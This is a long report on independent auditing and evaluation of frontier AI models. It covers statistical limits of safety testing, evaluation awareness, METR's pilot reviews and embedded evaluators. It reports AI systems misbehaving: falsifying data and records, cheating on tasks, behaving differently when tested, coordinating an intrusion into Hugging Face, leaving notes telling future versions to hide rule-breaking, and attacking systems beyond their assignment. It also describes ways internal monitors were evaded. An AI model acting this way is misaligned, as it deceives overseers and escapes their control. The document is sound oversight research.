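Suppose that Larkspur's model has a fixed probability *p* of giving dangerous help whenever someone asks for it. An assessor makes *n* independent requests and sees no failures. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, the assessor looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

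(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model gives no dangerous answers in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A higher rate is possible, but it would produce a clean run less than one time in 20. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the assessor would need about 300,000 clean trials. If people made a million requests a day like those tested, a failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 dangerous answers a day, and even a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean ten.

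OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.015% for those runs. The rate without the explanation was more than ten times that, so the bound did not hold when the prompt changed.

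The rule therefore assumes that the trials resemble real use, that they are independent, and that the assessor notices every failure. Testing 300 rewordings of one request may provide little more evidence than a single trial. If an automated grader catches only half the failures, the bound doubles.

OpenAI tried to make its trials realistic by replaying 54,218 tasks its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra write a new ending, while another model simulated any tool responses. A monitor flagged no behaviour at the highest severity, which would give a bound of about 1 in 18,000. To check the realism, OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated endings and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would have meant it could not tell them apart. The simulation is therefore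 fairly realistic for coding at OpenAI, but the public uses Astra for many other things.

### Models that recognise tests

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. This assumption may fail if the model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every time and still be dangerous in use.

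In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of ordinary use, then asked each model which kind each transcript was. They scored the answers by AUROC, roughly the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each closed-source family, the newest model did best.

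These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, which may differ from what they notice unprompted. Li and colleagues also found that every judge model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and they had to correct for this.

Models also bring up, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. In Apollo's tests of Astra, the chain of thought included expressions of awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had three days to test the model and could read its chain of thought on only two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour did not provide "substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend.

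A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, one of its own models, which found that the model recognised a test without saying so in 6.5% of cases and said so in only 0.8%. In June 2026 Anthropic described evaluation awareness in its later Mythos 5 model as "significant, and not always verbalized". The news site Transformer noted that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors, so its true rate of awareness may be higher than Apollo's figures.

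A model's awareness of being tested matters for assurance only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Apollo Research edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it then took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers.

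Anthropic tried suppressing the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's finding that this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic suggested that the model might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or that wondering whether a request is a test might be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

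If a model recognises tests, the bound from the 3/*n* rule could be much weaker. Suppose Larkspur's model recognises 90% of tests and never fails in those, but fails at its normal rate in the others. Only about 30 of 300 clean trials would then be evidence about its failure rate in real use, and the upper bound on that rate would rise from 1% to about 10%. If the model recognised every test, the trials would give no bound.

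Running more tests does not by itself reveal whether a model behaves differently in test-like and realistic settings. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two hypothetical models. One always behaves well in test-like settings and always badly in realistic ones. The other behaves well half the time in both. In an equal mix of settings, both models average 50%, however many runs the assessor adds. To tell them apart, the assessor has to score the two kinds of setting separately and compare the results.

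Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference between a model's scores in tests and in real use the evaluation differential. In their example, a developer claims that its model will scheme in no more than 10% of real cases, and the model schemes in 5% of tests. If scheming is 20 percentage points more common in real use, the true rate is 25%, so the claim is false even though the test appeared to support it. The numbers are invented, but they show why claims that a rate is low are vulnerable. A finding that a model *can* do something dangerous still holds, because the assessor has seen it happen.

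Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises, where it sometimes attacked software projects outside its assignment. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is weaker evidence about what it would do outside a simulation. Relying on that would be risky, because other developers' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

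### What deeper access might restore

Apollo Research argues that outside assessors need more than black-box access to deal with this. Its proposal, written with AVERI, the institute that led the work on AI Assurance Levels, would at minimum let assessors read the raw chain of thought, fine-tune the model, and test versions with fewer safeguards. The chain of thought reveals awareness that the model puts into words, and helps show whether a deception was deliberate.

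Assessors would need the model's activations to look for signs that it represents its situation as a test, even if its written output doesn't mention one. Apollo also wants assessors to have access to steering, in which researchers alter the activations while the model runs. An assessor could weaken the representations linked to being tested and see whether the model behaves worse. Apollo says outside assessors should get equivalents of any such tools that a developer uses in its own tests.

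Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, but the o3 experiment supports its case, because nobody could have edited the model's reasoning through an ordinary public interface. It is less clear whether deeper access would be enough. Mowshowitz reports that steering reduced Opus 4.6's stated awareness of being tested but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness. An assessor could therefore see fewer mentions of testing and wrongly conclude that the model had stopped noticing. Deeper access would probably help assessors better estimate the gap between tests and real use, but not close it.

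### Whether limited assurance is worth having

Some researchers doubt that any current method can support high assurance. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about settings outside the test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that people are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Brundage and colleagues themselves judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible in January 2026. A forum post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that some of the verdicts in Anthropic's report are more confident than its methods justify.

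The usual reply is that limited evidence is better than none. Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Mallen, despite his doubts, thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks to pursue very long-term goals. Brundage and colleagues think that AAL-1 work provides meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment.

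Both sides can be right, because the objection is to claims of high assurance and the reply defends only a weaker kind. But even a "limited" conclusion needs sufficient evidence. Under the IAASB's rules, a practitioner who cannot get it must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. Apollo did something close to declining when it said that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra proved little. Without that caveat, the rates would have looked much more reassuring.

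For Larkspur, a useful limited conclusion might be that the assessors made 300 independent requests over three weeks and saw no dangerous answers, but that the model mentioned being tested in 120 cases. The assessors would add that they did not examine the company's internal models or the security of its weights. A hospital group could infer from the remaining 180 requests that the failure rate was below about 1.7%, provided that those requests resembled its own use and the model had not recognised them as tests without saying so.

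## Voluntary pilot evaluations

In a pilot evaluation, an outside tester examines a developer's model on terms the developer has agreed to, partly to learn how such work could be done. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it evaluates models both to understand what they can do and to try out arrangements for third-party evaluators. A pilot can therefore succeed as an experiment even if the public learns little about the model from it.

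METR, or the project it grew out of, did the work in five of the six cases below. METR's *Featured Research* also lists tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen that had no company involvement. METR didn't need consent for these because anyone can download and run the models. It does need an agreement to test a model before release, read internal documents or interview staff.

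### GPT-4

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began, tested early versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. OpenAI had invited ARC and other outside experts to look for risks. ARC wanted to know whether the model could keep running and spread without human help. Its staff connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. They found it ineffective at earning money, setting up new copies and making itself harder to shut down.

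OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 says that ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and both improvements could help a model act on its own. ARC's finding therefore applied to a weaker model than the one the public got. The card also gave no threshold at which the model would have failed.

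ARC's access would have been too limited for an audit of the released model. METR said in 2024 that it had not audited anything, which would include this work. The tests were useful mainly as a precedent, because they showed that a developer could let outsiders test an unreleased model and publish the results.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

Three years later, METR had better access for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026. It received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about the model and supplied a guide to setting up Codex. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.

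METR set out to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, meaning the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate then depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating:

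| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model's limits. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement.

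METR still reached a conclusion. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This criterion predated the tests, although OpenAI had written it. But METR based its judgement largely on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An accountant giving assurance would have needed to establish how reliable those scores were.

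OpenAI's right to approve the post is the clearest reason not to call this an audit. According to METR, the two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Even if METR's account is accurate, it does not show what OpenAI would have done with an alarming result.

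The evaluation also showed that pre-release tests can reveal little about a model's intentions. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because the company would probably also catch something worse. But if a later model misbehaved less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR said that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot determine whether this has happened, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

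### Anthropic's risk reports

In another kind of pilot, an outside evaluator reviews the developer's own argument. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It asked METR to comment on the argument and on the passages it planned to redact. METR received a draft on 20 August and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on 28 October.

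METR saw the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests of the models' alignment. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability, and that METR knew about any surprising features that would affect what the model could do. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff in private. By publication, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account did not substantially contradict the checklist.

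Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may keep the intentions but learn not to write them down. When METR followed up by asking for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR later said its questions had helped Anthropic notice miscommunications among its own staff. Over the whole process, the number of problems METR listed fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant, although some on the final list were new.

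METR agreed, with reservations, that the risk was low. It thought Opus 4 might be able to pursue bad goals "instinctively", without reasoning about them in words, and that Anthropic had understated how far evaluation awareness could distort its tests. METR thought the conclusion held despite these doubts, partly because the model was not very capable, a reason that will weaken as models improve.

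Of the six cases, this one most resembles an accountant's attestation engagement. Anthropic made a written claim, and METR examined the evidence, said whether it agreed, and sorted its objections by whether they affected the conclusion. But nobody had defined how small a "very low" risk had to be, and METR gave no formal level of assurance. Anthropic also had the right to review the text before publication, though it made no changes.

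Most of the evidence came from Anthropic. METR acknowledged that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. For example, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The review could therefore catch honest mistakes, as it did with the chain of thought, but it probably could not detect careful deception.

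METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's reports, and it has not always agreed with them. In March METR (2026) accepted that the risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but pointed to some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. An assessor that depends on a company's goodwill can evidently publish an unwelcome finding, though it is harder to know how many findings such an assessor softens.

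The two latest pieces of work, both by METR, came out on 5 November 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic could redact non-public information from both, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

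METR used that right to say that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence it found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the acceleration would be commercially harmful and could show other developers how to go faster.

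Secret evidence does not by itself disqualify an audit. But no inspector checks METR's work, as may happen with a financial auditor, so readers of a heavily redacted assessment have to trust METR's judgement.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried to examine several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The report covers the AI agents that these companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not they planned to release the models. A company's staff may use a powerful model for months before its release, and tests tied to the release would miss any harm the model did in that time.

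Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also answered a questionnaire, giving non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what non-public information METR could disclose, and then wrote a public report on all four. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them robust against a serious effort by the company to stop them.

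METR said in its *Progress Report* (2026) that its broad access had let it reach this conclusion without the caveats earlier projects had needed. It also ran its own tests instead of only reviewing the companies' arguments. But it did not set a level of risk at which a company would fail, and it gave no verdict on individual companies.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response to their comments. But METR listed several ways in which the terms still favoured the companies:

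- A company could leave without anyone announcing it, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- A company could redact or anonymise information about itself. METR mentioned this only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

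METR said its need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced these choices. The right to leave silently is the most serious problem. Suppose six companies had joined and the two with the weakest monitoring had dropped out. METR would have published a report on the other four, and readers could not have known that it covered only the better companies. There is no evidence that this happened, but the agreements allowed it.

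The lack of comparisons also limits who can use the report. A legislator can use it to learn what kinds of risk exist across the industry, but a customer choosing between Google and Anthropic learns almost nothing about which is safer.

The improvement in publication terms did not last. Five weeks after the report came out on 19 May, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had the right to approve that evaluation. Under voluntary arrangements, an assessor has to negotiate its independence again for each project.

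### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. Two METR staff members went to OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract. METR published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August.

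The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how good its own investigation was, how training had produced such agents, or whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The report therefore contains useful information about the agents but very little about how OpenAI managed them.

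The investigators originally had two days on site. They noted gaps in the data in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, which would tend to over-represent the attackers. On the last visit, OpenAI brought the total to about 1,300 by adding a broader set, chosen by searching for agents that had used the main message board. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

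Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days. METR said they often ran to many millions of tokens each. If they averaged two million, the whole set came to about 2.6 billion tokens, or roughly two billion words. One person would need about 65 years to read that much at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents. They warned that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers, and that their work was hard to spot-check because both the transcripts and the analysis were difficult to interpret. The magazine Mother Jones criticised the investigation partly on these grounds, quoting Greenblatt as saying that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

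Another, less obvious weakness of the analysis was that the investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to read the material. METR did not report any sign that this biased the results, but an auditor would probably want to repeat part of the analysis with another company's model.

METR stated several other limits:

- The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.
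- They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to request data.
- Some of the agents' communication took place outside the records they had. OpenAI estimated that the main message board held at least 95% of what the agents had sent through the software system that hosted it.
- In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record. METR saw only small-scale falsification, but said it might have missed more sophisticated cases.

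The last of these is unusual because the AI systems under investigation had altered the records. Auditors normally worry that managers have done this.

The investigators did make some checks similar to an auditor's. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the transcripts covered the vast majority of the relevant activity.

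OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms of the work. It limited the public version to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. But METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. In its evaluation of Sol two months earlier, METR had cited the lack of changes to its tone as a sign of independence.

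METR acknowledged that its staff knew a report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators after an accident, and that this made them more cautious in some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations. But without this agreement, the public would have had to rely mostly on accounts from the two companies involved.

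### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and the American CAISI also depend on developers to agree to testing. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory power to demand access to a model.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes both the order and the September accord as voluntary.

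The administration finalised its framework for these reviews by the beginning of August but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore do not know what standards the government asks companies to meet. Neither the government nor the company has to publish the results, or even say whether the company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that his company had submitted Astra and that the process was "productive". The reviewers may well have used fixed criteria and reached a conclusion, but the public cannot see either and so has little to rely on.

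CAISI has become less open. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The government had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings to please the technology industry, while others think it could bring more influence and money. A government tester does not need a developer's fees, but it may still face pressure from politicians. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from both commercial and political influence.

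### The cases against the seven conditions

The table below rates each case against the seven conditions for an audit. "Partly" covers a wide range, and several of the ratings are debatable.

| Condition | GPT-4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's 2025 report | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | Government tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
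| Defined subject or claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Criteria fixed beforehand | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Confidential in the US |
| Sufficient access | No | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Varies |
| Conclusion with a level of assurance | Conclusion only | Conclusion only | Conclusion only | Conclusion only | Answers to set questions | Varies |
| Report without a developer's veto | Unclear | No | No | Partly | Partly | No duty to publish in the US |
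| Accountability of the examiner | No | No | No | No | No | Partly, to the government |

Access has improved a great deal since 2023, but criteria have not kept up. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff members who investigated the Hugging Face incident, attributes this gap to the state of the science. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She argued that companies do not make standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

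If Cotra is right, better contracts could give METR more access and freedom to publish, but they would not turn its work into auditing, because someone would first have to develop criteria. Anthropic's risk reports are a partial counterexample, because METR said in May 2026 that one of them did not adequately support its own conclusion. An assessor can make that kind of finding without an agreed measure of risk, as long as the developer has written down a claim and the reasons for it.

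### Who pays for the work

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its research page. It is supported by donors, whom it credited in its report on March to June 2026 with helping it hire researchers and operations staff. Other testers do take payment. Google compensated the outside groups that tested Gemini 1.5, according to its paper on the model.

METR accepts free access to models and free computing credits. It estimated that it used about $400,000 in OpenAI credits over six days in the Hugging Face investigation, which is about what Brundage and colleagues expect a whole AAL-1 audit to cost. METR cannot pay salaries with these credits, so they are a weaker inducement than a fee. But it could hardly have analysed so many transcripts so quickly without them, and OpenAI decided how many credits it got and how fast it could use them.

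Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's own test of independence: evaluators should not hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. METR refuses payment, which removes much of the financial dependence. Operational dependence is harder to avoid, since METR's work requires unreleased models that only a few companies have.

Donations also limit a non-profit auditor to the work its donors will support, whereas an auditor that charges fees can grow with demand. If every frontier developer wanted a review several times a year, someone would probably have to find another source of money that the developers did not control.

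### What the pilots have changed

The most direct benefit would be that outsiders find a dangerous flaw before release and the developer fixes it as a result. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American institutes with findings of this kind. The best-documented correction in METR's work was to a report, in which Anthropic corrected its account of how it had trained models already on the market because METR had asked about pressure on the chain of thought. Anthropic later published more about the problem and suggested steps to reduce such pressure in future models, and METR called those steps promising. METR's review may have contributed to this later work, but Anthropic could also have found the problem by itself.

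The pilots have also given assessors experience with methods an auditor could use, such as checklists that a company has to answer, private interviews with staff, and public statements about redactions. METR has argued that these methods are easier to develop without "the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". A company is probably more willing to try an unfamiliar procedure if it knows it can stop.

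Some developers have since accepted stronger terms. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams and let METR publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November, but Mother Jones objected that OpenAI would still control much of what the assessors could see.

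## Evaluators embedded inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff. METR did a short version of this when it spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders roughly the access their own employees have. Both companies have since signed up assessors, on quite different terms.

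### What an embedded evaluator can see

Most outside testers send queries to a copy of a model over the internet. But developers increasingly use their strongest models themselves, to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, argues that the danger from this use depends on the company as well as the model, because it matters which tasks staff give the models, what the models have permission to do, and whether anyone acts when the monitoring system raises an alarm. A tester who sees only the model cannot check these things.

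Their main example is a March 2026 pilot at Anthropic, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The employee found that changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read from the computer they run on) made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which made the system much less likely to check that traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

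METR and Redwood Research ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a potential way for Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes, as a permanent team could have done.

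Embedding also lets an assessor see how a model was trained. Suppose that halfway through training, Larkspur's model starts cheating on coding tasks and writing about it in its chain of thought. Larkspur penalises any reasoning that mentions cheating, and the mentions stop. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may still cheat without writing about it. An assessor who gets only the final checkpoint sees no mention of cheating in either case. An assessor with the training records can read the earlier transcripts, see when the penalty began, and test the checkpoints from before and after it.

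UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from the user. A test of the finished model could reveal this behavior only if the model still did it during the test.

Apollo Research argues for outside reviews of training runs partly because developers cannot publish everything that supports their claims about training. An outsider can read the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. Apollo also thinks that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, so an outside group could pool that expertise and use it at several developers. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could, and that pooling works only if such reviews become normal across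 the industry.

Charnock and colleagues prefer embedded evaluators to work on site, partly for the developer's sake, although they could in principle work from home as some employees do. Remote assessors need login details that an attacker might steal, and a copy of the company's internal systems built for outsiders soon goes out of date. But an evaluator in the building will see and overhear more trade secrets. To limit this risk, Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, separate rooms, and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. Few organisations can do this work, and staff who move into a developer's offices are not available to test models before release.

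### The promises of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps and said Anthropic would take the first on its own. In that step, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, each company would give a team of third-party evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models during and after training. Amodei wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

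OpenAI's Sam Altman replied on X the same day. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt them too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support, though Nadella cautioned that a handful of entities should not control the oversight.

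The White House accord followed on 29 September. It promises "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. According to NPR, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it.

None of the three gives an outsider a legal right to enter a company. Amodei's is the most specific because it states both the level of access and what evaluators would do, but it commits only Anthropic, and only in that people can see whether the company keeps its word. Altman's sets the same level of access for OpenAI but does not say how long evaluators would stay or what they would check. The accord covers more companies but requires much less of them. It calls for an independent, external auditor or evaluator without specifying what that person can see, so a company could arguably comply by hiring a firm to read its documents.

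The difference became important in November, when OpenAI signed its agreements with assessors. OpenAI said the work supports its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise. He thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but fall well short of employee-level access.

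### Proposed terms

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of testing organisations, published an open letter that more than 100 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. The evaluator is independent and keeps full editorial control. No frontier developer owns or governs it or gives it other significant business, and it accepts no payment that depends on what it finds.
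2. The developer takes in several evaluating organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
3. The evaluator is open about its methods, findings, access and terms. It can speak to the company's board without a filter, and the developer can redact only for a limited time and to protect such things as trade secrets, privacy and security.
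4. The developer cannot retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, whether by suing it or by cutting off its money.
5. The evaluator gets the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff.

The letter is stricter about the developer's conduct than the evaluator's. It calls for someone to standardise and enforce conditions like these, but does not say what should happen to an evaluator that does poor work.

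Charnock and colleagues go into more practical detail. They break the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions, each with a range of answers:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
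| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments take place? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, unannounced | Continuous work, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of them beforehand |
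| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
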